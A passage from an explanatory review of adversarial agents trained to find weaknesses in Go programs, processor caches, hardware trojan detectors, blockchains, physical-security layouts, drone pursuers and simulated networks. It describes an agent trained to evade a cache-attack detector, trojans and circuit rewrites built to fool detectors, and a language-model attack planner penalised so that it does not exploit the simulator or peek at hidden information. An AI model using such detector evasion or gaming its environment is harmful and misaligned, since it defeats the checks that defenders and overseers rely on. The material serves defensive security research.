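The human wins are better evidence of a shared weakness than the attacker's few wins against other programs. A person who understands the idea can adapt it when the opponent replies differently, while a memorised sequence of moves would stop working. The human wins also matter for security outside Go, since someone could find a weakness in an open program and use it against a closed one.

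### Attempts to close the hole

Go programs should be relatively easy to defend because they play far better than people, an attacker has a limited choice of moves, and a program doesn't have to give up playing strength to be secure. Tseng and colleagues wanted a program that makes no losing blunder a human would avoid, that takes a great deal of computing to attack, and that can overcome its weaknesses by searching more.

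Wu had already begun training KataGo against the ring attack in December 2022, by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where one was under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original ring attacker won none of its 50 games against a version of KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days. It still used a ring, and won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

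Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and found an unrelated weakness. In the *gift attack*, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. It then needs to capture a stone in return, but that move would repeat an earlier position, which Go forbids. KataGo's network receives a list of the moves this rule forbids, but KataGo gives up the stones anyway. The attacker was trained about 6% as much as KataGo. It won 91% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits, but did less well when KataGo searched more.

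The second defence had nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, and then the attacker trained against the new KataGo. Only 18% of KataGo's training games were against the attacker, so that it would stay good at ordinary Go. The final version lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. But the last attacker, which had trained against that final version, won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits.

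Another attacker, which hadn't played any of the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the defender's computing. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds had helped somewhat. To a human, these ring attacks look much alike and are about equally easy to stop, but KataGo had to learn to stop each variation almost separately.

The third defence replaced KataGo's *convolutional* network. Each layer of such a network combines information mostly from neighbouring points, which could explain why KataGo misread a ring that stretched across the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a *vision transformer*, which can relate any two points directly. The program reached the level of top human players but lost 78% of its games to a ring attacker at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, which had never played against a vision transformer, also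 won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

The table shows how attackers fared after training against each defence. The 27% figure comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website of sample games.

| Defence | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on early passing | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
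| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers had different amounts of training. For example, KataGo probably did worse in May 2024 than in December 2023 because Tseng and colleagues had trained a better attacker, not because KataGo itself had become weaker.

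A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers has had some success against the old attacker. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Lin and colleagues (2024) started 720 games from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The attacker won 70% of them against an ordinary convolutional network and 24% against the mixed network. But the researchers didn't retrain the attacker against the mixed network, and earlier defences had also done well until someone retrained the attacker against them.

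Ju and colleagues trained both of their networks on a million human games, with no self-play, and the ordinary one was still vulnerable to the ring. This casts some doubt on self-play as the main cause. Tseng and colleagues had concluded it was the likely one because changing the network hadn't helped. Rings are rare in human games too, so a shortage of examples may matter more than where the games come from. These were small networks starting from difficult positions, however, so self-play may still be part of the problem.

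Stopping a known attack takes relatively little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, and they suggest looking for faster ways to find them. Wang and colleagues also found that attacking KataGo took more computing after it had trained on ring positions, so enough of this training might make an attack impractical.

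In the March 2026 interview, Wu called the weakness "still unsolved" as a research problem. He said that hand-made examples had corrected the vast majority of the positions KataGo used to misjudge, but that there were too many combinations to cover them all, and some large rings would still fool it. In August, KataGo's developers added the first transformer networks to its main training run, after finding them stronger and more efficient than the old ones. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to train an attacker against the transformer networks.

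## What have trained attackers found in processors and blockchains?

A program can reveal a secret through its effect on how fast other programs run. Processors keep recently used data in a *cache*, a small, fast memory that several programs often share. Data in the cache comes back quickly (a *hit*), while other data has to come from the slower main memory (a *miss*). Because the cache is small, loading one program's data often pushes out another's. A spying program can fill part of the cache with its own data, wait, and then read the data back. If an item comes back slowly, another program has probably used that part of the cache in the meantime.

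The spy program learns roughly which memory address the victim used, without reading anything it isn't allowed to read. Encryption programs often look up table entries at positions that depend on the secret key. Nakanishi and Akiyama explain that an attacker who repeats the measurement for every entry can reconstruct the whole key. The attacker only has to run an ordinary program on a processor core that shares cache memory with the victim's core.

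Experts have published cache attacks of this kind since 2005 and were still finding new variants in 2022. Researchers can therefore check that an agent finds the known attacks before they rely on it to look for new ones. The Go researchers couldn't do this because they had no comparable list of attacks on KataGo.

### Cache attacks as a guessing game

*AutoCAT* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) frames the search for cache attacks as a guessing game. At the start of each round, the environment picks a secret address for the victim. On each move, the agent can read one of its own addresses and see whether it gets a cache hit or a miss, let the victim run, or guess the secret, which ends the round. In some versions, the agent can also clear an address from the cache. The reward is 1 for a correct guess, -1 for a wrong one, and -0.01 for every other move.

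With two possible secrets, a blind guess scores 0 on average, while an attack that takes ten moves and then always guesses correctly scores 0.90. The small penalty for each move encourages the agent to find short attacks. The agent receives no examples of known attacks and no description of how the cache chooses which data to remove.

Luo and colleagues tried this on 17 simulated cache set-ups and listed the known attack families that could work on each. The agent found a working attack on all 17, usually from a listed family. One attack combined two families. Some attacks were shorter than the textbook versions. A textbook attack checks all four places the victim might have used, but the agent checked only three, since the fourth can be inferred by elimination. On other set-ups, the agent's attacks included unnecessary moves because training had stopped at a local optimum.

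Rediscovering known attacks shows that the search works on problems about as hard as those attacks. It is weaker evidence that the search would work on harder problems, and these simulated caches had at most 16 slots, far fewer than real caches have. The search was still much more efficient than random search. The agent needed about a million moves to find one standard attack on an eight-slot cache, while Luo and colleagues calculate that random search would take about 369 million on average.

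The *partition-locked cache* lets a program lock its data in place so that no other program can push it out. According to an earlier mathematical analysis, this design was secure if attacker and victim shared no memory. In about an hour of training on a simulated version, the agent found a leak. Reading locked data doesn't push anything out, but it does change the cache's record of what programs used recently, which affects what gets pushed out next. A designer therefore has to protect this record as well as the data. The analysis had used a simplified cache without the record. Other researchers had already published the weakness, but the agent found it independently.

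The game can also test an attack detector. Luo and colleagues trained one on ordinary programs and a textbook attack, and it classified 98.8% of its test cases correctly. They then ran three attackers against it, all of which guessed the secret almost perfectly.

| Attacker | Guesses per move | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook attack | 0.163 | 99.7% |
| Agent trained without the detector | 0.228 | 71.5% |
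| Agent trained against the detector | 0.168 | 0.3% |

Avoiding detection slowed the agent by about a quarter, but it was still slightly faster than the textbook attack. A detector trained on one fixed attack evidently learns to recognise little else. *MACTA* goes further and trains cache attackers and detectors together.

### From simulation to real processors

Luo and colleagues also trained the agent directly on three Intel processors, where its attacks guessed correctly at least 99.3% of the time. Intel doesn't document how several of these processors' caches choose what to push out, and working this out by hand can take up to 100 hours, before any attack is designed. The agent found attacks within several hours. The attacks ran on real caches but against a staged victim, which shared a single process with the attacker. The measuring tool also gave access to only one small section of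 the cache at a time.

Most cache attacks cause cache misses, so some alarms go off when a program has an unusual number of them. Luo and colleagues simulated a strict version that ended the round whenever the victim had a miss. In this simulation, the agent found a new attack that overlaps steps from two recently published techniques and causes the victim no misses. The researchers worked out the principle behind the attack, named it StealthyStreamline, and adapted it by hand to the larger caches of four real Intel processors.

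On those processors, StealthyStreamline carried between 22% and 71% more data per second than the earlier attack it most resembles. The test measured how fast one part of a program could pass a message to another through the cache, so it shows how much data the leak can carry but doesn't demonstrate theft from another user. Designers can't rely on counting the victim's cache misses alone to detect an attack.

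Speed matters if chip companies are to use such a tool. Nakanishi and Akiyama cite an industry survey in which checking that a chip works took 56% of project time on average, and 68% of projects ran late. One AutoCAT training run took over two hours on their machine. They used the same 17 set-ups to test their penalty for moves that leave the cache unchanged. The penalty saved the most time, 28%, where the victim used a single address, because clearing the others was wasted effort. It works only in simulation so far, because checking whether a real cache has changed can itself change it.

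### Leaks from work the processor throws away

To save time, a modern processor starts on instructions before it knows whether the program will need them, and discards the results if the program doesn't. This is *speculative execution*. The discarded work can still leave traces in the cache, where a timing attack can read them. Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses that researchers disclosed in 2018, both work this way. More have followed, including Downfall, which became public in August 2023, five years after the industry had dealt with Meltdown.

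Tol, Derya and Sunar (2025), in *μRL*, trained an agent to look for such leaks on two real Intel processors, one from the Skylake-X generation and one from the newer Raptor Lake. The agent built sequences of up to ten instructions, one at a time. It had 12,598 instructions to choose from on the Skylake-X chip, which makes about 10⁴¹ possible sequences of ten. Almost none of them leak anything, so a reward for leaks alone would have been extremely sparse. In simplified form, the reward was

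reward = (discarded work + leaked bytes) / number of instructions

The processor's built-in counters measure the discarded work. Reward shaping usually requires the designer to know part of the attack, but this reward mostly avoids that requirement. Every leak of this type involves discarded work, so the reward can guide the agent towards one without anyone knowing which instructions will cause it. However, it also steers the search towards that one type of leak.

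To measure the leaked bytes in the formula, Tol and colleagues planted known data, ran the agent's sequence, and checked whether the data showed up in the cache. They counted a leak only if adding a barrier against speculation made it disappear. The agent had no examples of known attacks, but it did have some prior knowledge. One of OpenAI's pretrained text models, which had presumably learned something about code, turned the agent's instruction sequence into the list of numbers that the agent received as input.

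Tol and colleagues collected 27 days of data from the Skylake-X chip and 20 days from the Raptor Lake chip. They sorted the leaking sequences by hand and identified eight classes of leak that, as far as they know, nobody had documented. Two appeared on both chips, one only on Skylake-X and five only on Raptor Lake. One class comes from arithmetic errors that the processor normally ignores, and another from switching between two older families of arithmetic instructions. A third involves an instruction that, according to Intel's documentation, makes the processor finish earlier work before it fetches anything new, but in some combinations the instruction didn't stop speculation.

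These are only parts of an attack, because the discarded work must also be able to reach a secret. Tol and colleagues read a secret they had placed in the operating system's protected memory, but they first switched off Linux's protection against Meltdown. Their result therefore doesn't show that a normally configured computer is open to this attack. The protection, they found, blocks one route to the secret without changing the chip's underlying behaviour, so other software without similar protection might be vulnerable.

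Chip makers could get more from this method than outsiders because they can observe parts of the processor that the public counters don't cover. Programmers can already act on one of the findings. Intel advises them to clear the processor's state when switching between the two older instruction families. When Tol and colleagues did this, the hidden error surfaced normally.

### Trojans in circuit designs

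A chip can also contain a weakness put there on purpose. Most chip companies send their designs to outside factories, where an attacker could add a *hardware trojan*, a malicious circuit that activates only when a rare combination of signals occurs. Defenders try to trigger such a circuit with test inputs before the chip goes into use. Researchers had tested these methods on trojans placed at random, and often reported catching more than 90% of them.

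In *ATTRITION*, Gohil, Guo and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to choose which signals trigger a hardware trojan, favoring signals that can occur together but are unlikely to do so during testing. Across eight circuit designs, the strongest of the test-input methods caught about 85% of random trojans but only about a quarter of the agent's, even though the agent had never trained against that method's test inputs. The experiments used circuit designs, not manufactured chips. Designers can evaluate a detector on the agent's trojans instead of random ones, since an attacker has no reason to place a trojan at random.

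Other defenders use neural networks that examine a circuit as a graph of connected components. *AttackGNN* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2024) lists a reported detection rate of 98% for one such network, which locates trojans. The paper reports that its agent fooled this network on every circuit tested by rewriting the circuits without changing what they do.

The rewriting made circuits considerably larger, which might arouse suspicion. *NetDeTox* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reduced this growth by 25% to 55% on average, depending on the network under attack. It attacked networks built for related tasks, such as recognising copied designs. Reinforcement learning picks the part of the circuit to change and a pretrained language model plans the change, so this attacker doesn't start from zero information. Both projects give designers a simple way to test such a network, by rewriting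 a circuit without changing what it does and checking whether the network still gives the same answer.

### Taking more than a fair share of a blockchain

A blockchain can be attacked through its incentives, without a malicious circuit or leaked secret. A blockchain such as Bitcoin's is a shared record of payments with no central owner. *Miners* compete to add the next block of records by doing large amounts of computation, and earn a reward for each block that ends up in the accepted chain. If the chain splits, miners follow the longest branch, and blocks on the other branch earn nothing. A miner with 40% of the computing power should therefore earn about 40% of the rewards.

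In *selfish mining*, a miner gets a larger share of the rewards than its share of the blocks found. It does this by keeping new blocks secret and publishing them when they will make other miners' work worthless. Suppose a miner finds 40 of every 100 blocks, and selfish mining wastes 5 of its own blocks and 25 of everyone else's. It then has 35 of the 70 blocks in the accepted chain, so its share of the rewards rises from 40% to 50%.

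*SquirRL* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) trains agents to look for such attacks in simulation. For Bitcoin, the agent observes the lengths of its secret branch and the public branch, and whether the two are in a race. It can abandon its branch, keep it secret, or publish enough of it to tie with or overtake the public branch. When one miner is selfish and the rest are honest, this is a Markov decision process small enough to solve exactly, and earlier researchers had done so.

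Hou and colleagues could check their agent against the exact solution. If half the honest miners side with the selfish miner in a tie, selfish mining is profitable only for a miner with at least 25% of the computing power. Below that threshold, the agent learned to mine honestly, so it didn't report an attack where none was profitable. Above it, the agent's share of the rewards came within 1% of the best possible.

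A second check involved two groups of miners that can each send members to sabotage the other. Earlier work had calculated the *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither group can gain by changing only its own. Two agents that took turns adapting to each other came within 0.01 of this equilibrium.

#### Beyond the known solutions

The exact solution for Bitcoin assumes that the selfish miner's share of the computing power never changes. In practice, that share rises and falls as other miners come and go. Hou and colleagues simulated an attacker who started with 40%, using data on Bitcoin's total computing power from September and October 2019. The agent earned 58.5% of the rewards, compared with 56.6% for the strategy from the exact solution. This improvement is about as large as the typical variation between runs, and it was smaller on three other cryptocurrencies.

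The exact solution also assumes only one selfish miner. When Hou and colleagues added a second, the agent sometimes unexpectedly earned less than an honest miner would. The cause was that selfish miners in their simulation always acted after the honest one. Security researchers often use this order to represent the worst case, but it can be a handicap when there are several attackers, because an attacker who must move late can't copy an honest miner exactly. After Hou and colleagues changed the timing, the agent did better than an honest miner. It also did better than the single-miner strategy against a rival using that strategy, so the best strategy for a lone selfish miner isn't an equilibrium for two.

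Selfish mining was no longer profitable with three learning miners. When one agent became more aggressive during training, it lost income and soon went back to honest mining. Hou and colleagues note that nobody had observed selfish mining in practice, which fits this result, although there could be other reasons.

The agents' failure to find a profitable attack is more informative than most such failures, because the same tool had found the known attacks and the researchers had given the agents a bonus for withholding blocks during part of the training. But the new timing made the task much harder to learn, and the tool's default settings did poorly on it, so the agents may have missed a better attack.

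The most useful finding for designers concerns Ethereum, another large blockchain, whose developers planned to add a voting scheme called Casper FFG to make older blocks permanent. Voters put down a deposit, which grows if they back the winning block and shrinks if they back a losing one. An earlier analysis had shown that honest voting is an equilibrium when the attacker has less than a third of the votes, but it covered voting only in isolation.

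Hou and colleagues let an agent both mine and vote in a simplified model of the scheme. It learned to use secretly mined blocks to leave honest voters on the losing side, and its share of the voting rewards rose by up to 30% compared with honest behaviour. Honest voters who keep losing money may also leave, which would give the attacker a larger share of the votes. The attack no longer applies to Ethereum, which abandoned mining in 2022. The voting scheme had looked safe when analysed alone, and the attack appeared only when the agent could both mine and vote, so designers who add an incentive scheme to an existing one should train an attacker against the combination.

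## What have trained attackers found in physical security systems?

Programs that learn to attack guarded buildings train in simulation, because they can't practise by breaking into a real nuclear plant thousands of times. What they find depends on how well the simulator represents walls, sensors and guards. Sandia's attacker trains on imaginary facilities, so designers can learn about a kind of weakness from its behaviour, but not about any particular plant.

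The US Department of Energy funds the project through a programme that helps companies bring new types of reactor to market. Security costs for reactors "can be prohibitive", according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Advanced Reactor Safeguards and Security*. A 2021 report listed in Idaho National Laboratory's *Physical Security* puts the cost of protecting nuclear plants at about 7% of the total cost of generating their power, with labour accounting for half of that. A company that finds a weakness before building the plant also avoids an expensive rebuild.

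### How designers check a layout now

Experts set performance requirements, then design a system that combines detection (sensors that pick up an intruder), delay (barriers that slow the intruder down) and response (guards who arrive in time). They evaluate the design, revise it and evaluate it again. The evaluation includes *path analysis*, which searches for the route with the weakest defences, and *force-on-force analysis*, which simulates the confrontation between intruders and guards.

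In PathTrace, a path analysis program, a designer places walls, doors and sensors on a scaled image of the facility. The program turns the image into a network of places and gives each move between neighbouring places a score for how difficult it is for the intruder. The most vulnerable path is the one with the lowest total score, and Dijkstra's algorithm finds it by working outwards from the start.

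Suppose an intruder outside an imaginary site can enter yard A, with a difficulty of 2, or yard B, with a difficulty of 4. Getting to the hall has a difficulty of 5 from yard A and 1 from yard B, and getting from the hall to the target has a difficulty of 3. The algorithm always moves to the unvisited place with the lowest total and updates the totals of its neighbours. It starts with yard A, which gives the hall a total of 7. Yard B comes next and lowers the hall's total to 5. The hall then gives the target a total of 8. The weakest path runs through yard B, even though yard A is easier to enter. The answer is exact because no difficulty is negative, so once a place has the lowest total of those remaining, no detour can lower it.

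But the algorithm needs to know the weight of each step in advance, so PathTrace finds the best route for an intruder who never changes plans. An alarm changes those weights. Before the alarm, an intruder may do best to move slowly and avoid sensors. Once guards are on the way, speed matters more, and the original target may be out of reach.

### An intruder that changes its plan

The Sandia attacker can base each move on its location, whether it has been detected, and its distance from a secondary target. After the team switched from PPO to Dreamer, the attacker learned the most vulnerable path. Shoman and colleagues had planned to compare its paths with the exact ones from Dijkstra's algorithm, but Shoman's 2025 report gives no figure for how closely they matched. A match would show only that the attacker can solve the fixed problem, because Dijkstra's algorithm on a fixed graph can't be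 used to check what the attacker does after an alarm.

Shoman describes attackers that changed their plans after the alarm. Some gave up on the main target and went for a secondary one, while others tried to leave, sometimes through barriers they had already destroyed. Nobody programmed these changes, but the reward made them worthwhile because the attacker's task was to collect as much value as possible without being intercepted.

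A small calculation shows why this matters to a designer. Say the main target is worth 1 and a secondary target 0.4. Route A reaches the main target with probability 0.5, and an intruder detected on the way gets nothing. Route B reaches it with probability 0.45, but passes close to the secondary target, which a detected intruder can still reach half the time. The expected values are

route A: 0.5

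route B: 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.56

An analysis of the main target alone ranks route A as more dangerous than route B. An attacker that can change its plan prefers route B, so a designer who strengthened only route A would miss the larger risk. Designers could find this problem by hand, but the number of possible changes of plan grows quickly with the number of targets, barriers and detection points.

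The attacker's choices also reflect the values its designers assigned. It tried for secondary targets wherever it could because each one added to its reward. A real intruder might care about only one target, or about getting away. Shoman lists adversaries' motivations as something a future version could explore.

Sandia has since added ways to limit what the attacker knows and carries. Besides the "fog" that hides whole areas, Shoman describes a setting in which the attacker knows the building's layout but not its protective equipment. Designers can also restrict the attacker's tools. They could train one attacker with full knowledge and another with partial knowledge to see how much a design relies on secrecy. If the second did much worse, a leaked plan would be a serious problem. The team was still producing results from these features in April 2026.

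### Why designers can't rely on it yet

Training the Sandia attacker took up to 200 million steps, or 32 GPU-days, far less than the 2,223 GPU-days for the ring attacker in Go. But the Sandia attacker performs poorly in facilities it hasn't trained on. A designer comparing 20 layouts, with a full training run for each, would need up to 640 GPU-days.

People often ask Shoman whether the attacker can show the effect of a small design change or evaluate a facility it has never seen. In April 2026, his answer was "Not yet". Both are examples of *zero-shot* use, which means using a trained agent on a new problem without further training. The attacker has learned which actions work in a familiar environment, and it would have to explore a new one before it could act well there. The team is considering methods that robots use to map unfamiliar places, but these are usually designed for three-dimensional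 spaces, and Sandia's simulated facilities are two-dimensional.

Retraining the attacker after every small change isn't a complete solution either. Two training runs on the same layout can produce attackers of different strength, and that difference could easily be larger than the effect of moving one sensor. A designer would need several runs for each version of the layout to distinguish the effect of the change from the variation between runs.

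The standard measures of security also fit the learned attacker badly. One of them is the *critical detection point*, the last point on a path at which detection still leaves guards enough time to stop the intruder. Shoman reports that it doesn't map well onto the learned attacker, probably because it assumes an intruder who keeps going towards the same target. If the intruder turns back or picks another target, the time the guards have depends on a choice the intruder makes after the alarm. Shoman's team is working on measures that people can interpret.

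### The agent that designs defences

Sandia's other agent works on the defender's side, as a kind of auto-complete for security plans. An expert places the essential buildings and some of the defences, and the agent suggests how to improve an area. With each edit, it can replace the contents of one cell of the plan with any of 22 elements, such as a wall or a sensor. In simplified form, its reward for an edit is

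reward = added path length / scale₁ − ε × added cost / scale₂

The two scales bring path length and money into comparable ranges, and ε sets how much the owner cares about cost. Suppose an edit adds 6 to the scaled path length and 4 to the scaled cost. If ε = 0.5, the reward is 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4 and the agent learns to make the edit, but if ε = 2, the reward is 6 − 2 × 4 = −2 and the agent learns to avoid it.

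"Path length" here means how difficult a path is, rather than its physical distance. The program multiplies the delay at each barrier by the accumulated chance of detection. A barrier that takes 60 seconds to cross counts as 54 if that chance is 0.9, and as zero if there are no sensors, because an undetected intruder can take as long as necessary. The calculation is rough because it adds probabilities, so two sensors that each work 99% of the time count as 1.98. Shoman acknowledges that this isn't statistically valid for an evaluation, but the agent can still use it to judge whether one layout is better than another.

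There are too few real plans to train on, so the agent trained on random mazes filled with security elements. The prototype worked on an area of 36 by 36 cells, while a full design might be 400 by 400 or larger. The agent could change about 30% of the cells. It learned some edits that made the intruder's path much harder, but it tended to work in only one corner. It made its most useful edit in the first tenth of its steps, then kept undoing and redoing it. The reward counts only changes, so undoing and redoing an edit cancel out, which gave the agent little incentive to stop. In one layout, its edits made the intruder's path from a given starting point considerably easier.

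Training was also unstable. Some runs started badly and never recovered, and in others the agent found a good strategy and later lost it. Shoman suspects this was caused by the novelty bonus, which rewarded the agent for producing situations its world model couldn't yet represent well. Early in training, strange layouts were easier to make than good ones.

By April 2026, the design agent could improve layouts it had never seen, which surprised the team. A simpler agent also did better than the original, which divided the work between a "manager" that set goals and a "worker" that made the edits. Shoman doesn't know the reason for either result, though he wonders whether random mazes share some hidden feature. If they do, the agent's skill may not carry over to real buildings.

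After talking with stakeholders, the team decided to work on the attacker first because discovering how an adversary might behave seemed more important than designing layouts. There is also a technical argument for this order, since the design agent's reward comes from Dijkstra's algorithm, which teaches it to stop only intruders who never change their plans. Sandia hopes to eventually replace that calculation with a trained attacker and have both agents learn together.

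### Watching a robot patrol

Ward and colleagues tested patrolling robots against an intruder that learns from labelled examples rather than by reinforcement learning, so it isn't a trained attacker in the strict sense. The intruder gets one attempt to spend a set time, say 90 seconds, at some place in a building without a robot coming by. It watches before making its attempt. After 90 seconds, it can tell for each place whether an attempt begun at the start of that period would have worked. Each moment of watching therefore provides labelled examples, which train a small neural network to predict when and where an attempt will succeed.

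The intruder learns without attempting anything, so it doesn't need a first accidental success to learn from. The network starts with random settings in every trial, and the intruder becomes ready to act on its predictions after at least half the available time has passed. However, the threat model favours the intruder. It can see where every robot is at all times and can appear anywhere without raising suspicion, to represent a trusted person who has turned against the organisation. The robots also can't react to the intruder, because their movements are recordings.

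Ward and colleagues simulated teams of one to 12 robots patrolling three buildings with four different strategies. An intruder that learned succeeded in 69% of trials on average, compared with about 53% for one that chose its place and time at random. Their earlier learning model did no better than the random intruder in the time available. An intruder that struck as soon as it saw a robot leave a place succeeded in 37% of trials. An idealised intruder that knew exactly what the robots would do next succeeded in 96%, so a patrol that stops the learning intruder may still leave many openings.

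The most useful result for designers is that robots choosing their next stop at random did worst against the learning intruder. It beat them 74% of the time, compared with 64% for DTAP, a strategy in which robots divide up the places to visit through auctions. Choosing stops at random makes a patrol less predictable, but it sometimes left large areas unvisited for long periods. Ward and colleagues conclude that a patrol needs to cover the building efficiently, even if this makes it more predictable.

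The intruder that didn't learn also did better against the random patrol (60%) than against DTAP (42%), so the random patrol offered more openings. Learning added 14 percentage points against the random patrol and 22 against DTAP. DTAP was the better defence overall, but an intruder gained more from watching it.

A small test with three real robots in an office showed broadly the same pattern. But when the intruder had 20 minutes available and an attack took 30 seconds, a simple intruder that attacked wherever a robot had just left succeeded in all 25 trials, while the learning intruder succeeded in 23. This is a reason for designers to test against simple attackers as well as learned ones.

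### Drones that make their pursuers collide

In *Learning Cooperative Strategies for Drone Swarms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Llanes, Williams and colleagues trained teams of "evader" drones to reach a goal defended by "pursuer" drones. The aim was to teach drones to cooperate, but because the pursuers follow fixed rules, the results also test those rules. A pursuer using *pure pursuit* steers based on its target's current position and velocity. A pursuer using *augmented proportional navigation* also responds to the target's acceleration and to how the line between the two drones turns. Pursuers can accelerate harder than evaders, so a one-on-one contest is difficult for an evader.

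The table gives the share of evaders that reached the goal in simulation, with equal numbers on each side.

| Evaders | Against pure pursuit | Against augmented proportional navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Two, trained without pursuers | 14% | 11% |
| Two, trained one-on-one | 23% | 9.5% |
| Two, trained as a team | 96.5% | 94% |
| Four, trained as a team | 86% | 54% |

Evaders trained as a team won by luring the pursuers into each other. A hand-designed cooperative strategy from earlier research got 79% of evaders through in the two-against-two game when the pursuers used augmented proportional navigation. The more sophisticated pursuit rule made little difference against two trained evaders but a large difference against four. Tests with only two drones a side would therefore have suggested that the rules were about equally bad.

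Llanes and colleagues expected the evaders to need collisions between pursuers, so they rewarded the evaders for each one. This reward was a third of the one for reaching the goal in the two-against-two game, and two-thirds of it in the four-against-four game. The agents therefore didn't discover collisions as a tactic, but they did work out the manoeuvres that caused them. The pursuers were easy to trick into colliding because each knew only its own state and its target's. The obvious remedy is to let defending drones know where their teammates are and make them keep their distance, though the experiment didn't test pursuers that could do this.

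Llanes and colleagues retrained the evaders for small real drones and demonstrated them in a two-against-two flight. The evaders flew past the pursuers, drew them close enough together to count as a collision, and reached the goal. However, the rules were easier than in simulation: pursuers counted as colliding within 0.5 metres of each other instead of 0.2, and evaders were allowed to arrive at the goal faster. According to Sandia Lab News' *Teaching drones to play tag*, the team had trouble modelling how a draining battery affects rotor speed and how the wind from one drone affects another. A motion-capture system also tracked every drone precisely, whereas drones outside a laboratory would have noisier information.

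## What have trained attackers found in simulated computer networks?

Attackers of computer networks usually train in simulation too. They can also train on an *emulated* network, where virtual machines run real software, but this is slow. *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021) describes a framework called FARLAND, in which one game on an emulated network of ten machines took about ten minutes. At that speed, a thousand games in a row would take about a week. A *simulated* network replaces the software with rules about what each action does, and a game takes between a fraction of a second and a few minutes.

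This choice limits what an attacker can find. The attacker can discover that a defence protects the wrong machines, or that it works only if the attacker behaves in a particular way, but it can't discover a new software bug, because a simulated network contains no real programs.

### How a network becomes a game

A *host* is a computer on the network, such as a laptop or a server. For each host, the simulator records whether the attacker is unaware of it, knows which services it runs, has an ordinary user's access to it, or has full control. With each action, the attacker tries to move a host from one state to another. Breaking into a machine can take many commands in real life, but here it is a single action that succeeds or fails according to the simulator's rules.

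Both sides see only part of the network. The attacker has to scan for hosts, and the defender has to rely on alerts, some of them false. Many simulators include ordinary users, who cause some of the false alerts. Without these users, a defender could do well by reacting to any activity.

The defender can inspect a host, remove an intruder that has only limited access, set up decoys, or restore the host to a clean state. Restoring a host removes the intruder but interrupts the people using it. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the scoring for an early version of one popular game. Each turn, the defender loses 0.1 points for every ordinary host under the attacker's full control and 1 point for every server. If the attacker fully controls two ordinary hosts and a server for ten turns, the defender loses 10 × (0.1 + 0.1 + 1) = 12 points. The simplest way to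 reward an attacker is to give it the points the defender loses, though designers often write a separate reward.

### The test-beds and their scripted attackers

Microsoft released CyberBattleSim in 2021 for training attackers. *Preliminary Investigation into Uncertainty-Aware Attack Stage Classification* (2025) describes its network as a graph in which each machine is a node. The attacker can search a machine it controls for passwords or break into another machine remotely. According to Masukawa and colleagues, CyberBattleSim has no active defender, so it can't show how well an attack works against a defence that reacts.

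The CAGE challenges are public competitions to build the best defender. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), by the organisers, describes the first three. The first two involved a small company network with one defending agent, and the third involved a network of drones. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) adds new attacker actions to the second challenge and trains an attacker to find out how to use them, because a defender can't prepare for new actions until someone knows how attackers can use them. *CybORG++* (2024) reports serious bugs in the original simulator. Some of the defender's actions didn't work as intended, only certain break-ins reliably lowered the defender's score, and the defender sometimes couldn't see a break-in at all.

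The fourth challenge, CAGE 4, is now the standard test for teams of defenders. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) describes its network, which has a headquarters, two military networks in the field, and a contractor's network where the attacker starts. Five agents defend everything except the contractor's network. A simulated user occasionally falls for a phishing message and lets the attacker in somewhere new. The number of workstations and servers changes from game to game, so an attacker can't just memorise a route.

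CyberWheel, the third test-bed, bases the attacker's actions on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real intruders have used. It can simulate more than 100,000 hosts, but the experiments below used 15.

Each game comes with scripted attackers. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) explains that in the second CAGE challenge, B-Line starts with full knowledge of the network's layout, while Meander has to discover it. The CAGE 4 attacker picks a host and chooses its next action from a fixed table of probabilities. For example, when it has full control of a host but hasn't explored the surrounding network, it explores half the time and causes damage the other half. CyberWheel's default attacker follows the same steps on every host and disrupts servers in the order it found them. None of these attackers changes its strategy in response to the defence.

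The FARLAND researchers trained a defender on known attacker behaviour in a ten-machine network, then had the attacker mix in actions that ordinary users also take. The defender did significantly worse. This attacker was scripted too, so the experiment did not test how much damage a trained attacker could do.

### A language model that writes the whole attack

Masukawa and colleagues' Trident, published in August 2026, trains an attacker against defenders that had already learned by reinforcement learning. Its language model writes a complete strategy before the game begins, because asking the model to choose each of the 500 moves in a CAGE 4 game would take too much computing time.

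Three language models divide the work. The first summarises the record of an earlier game. The second, the *planner*, reads the summary and writes a strategy in a structured form. The third, the *coder*, turns the strategy into a program and has up to three attempts to get it running. The program then plays a full game against the defender, and the planner gets a reward based on the result. Only the planner learns. It is a version of Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024 with 7 billion *parameters* (the numbers that training adjusts).

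In CAGE 4, the attacker earns 0.3 points each time it gains full control of a host and 0.2 each time it disrupts one, with a bonus for speed and a small penalty for failed break-ins. The penalty is 5 points for a program that won't run and 10 points for each attempt to read information hidden from the attacker, such as which hosts are decoys. Without the second penalty, the planner might have learned to exploit the simulator instead of beating the defender.

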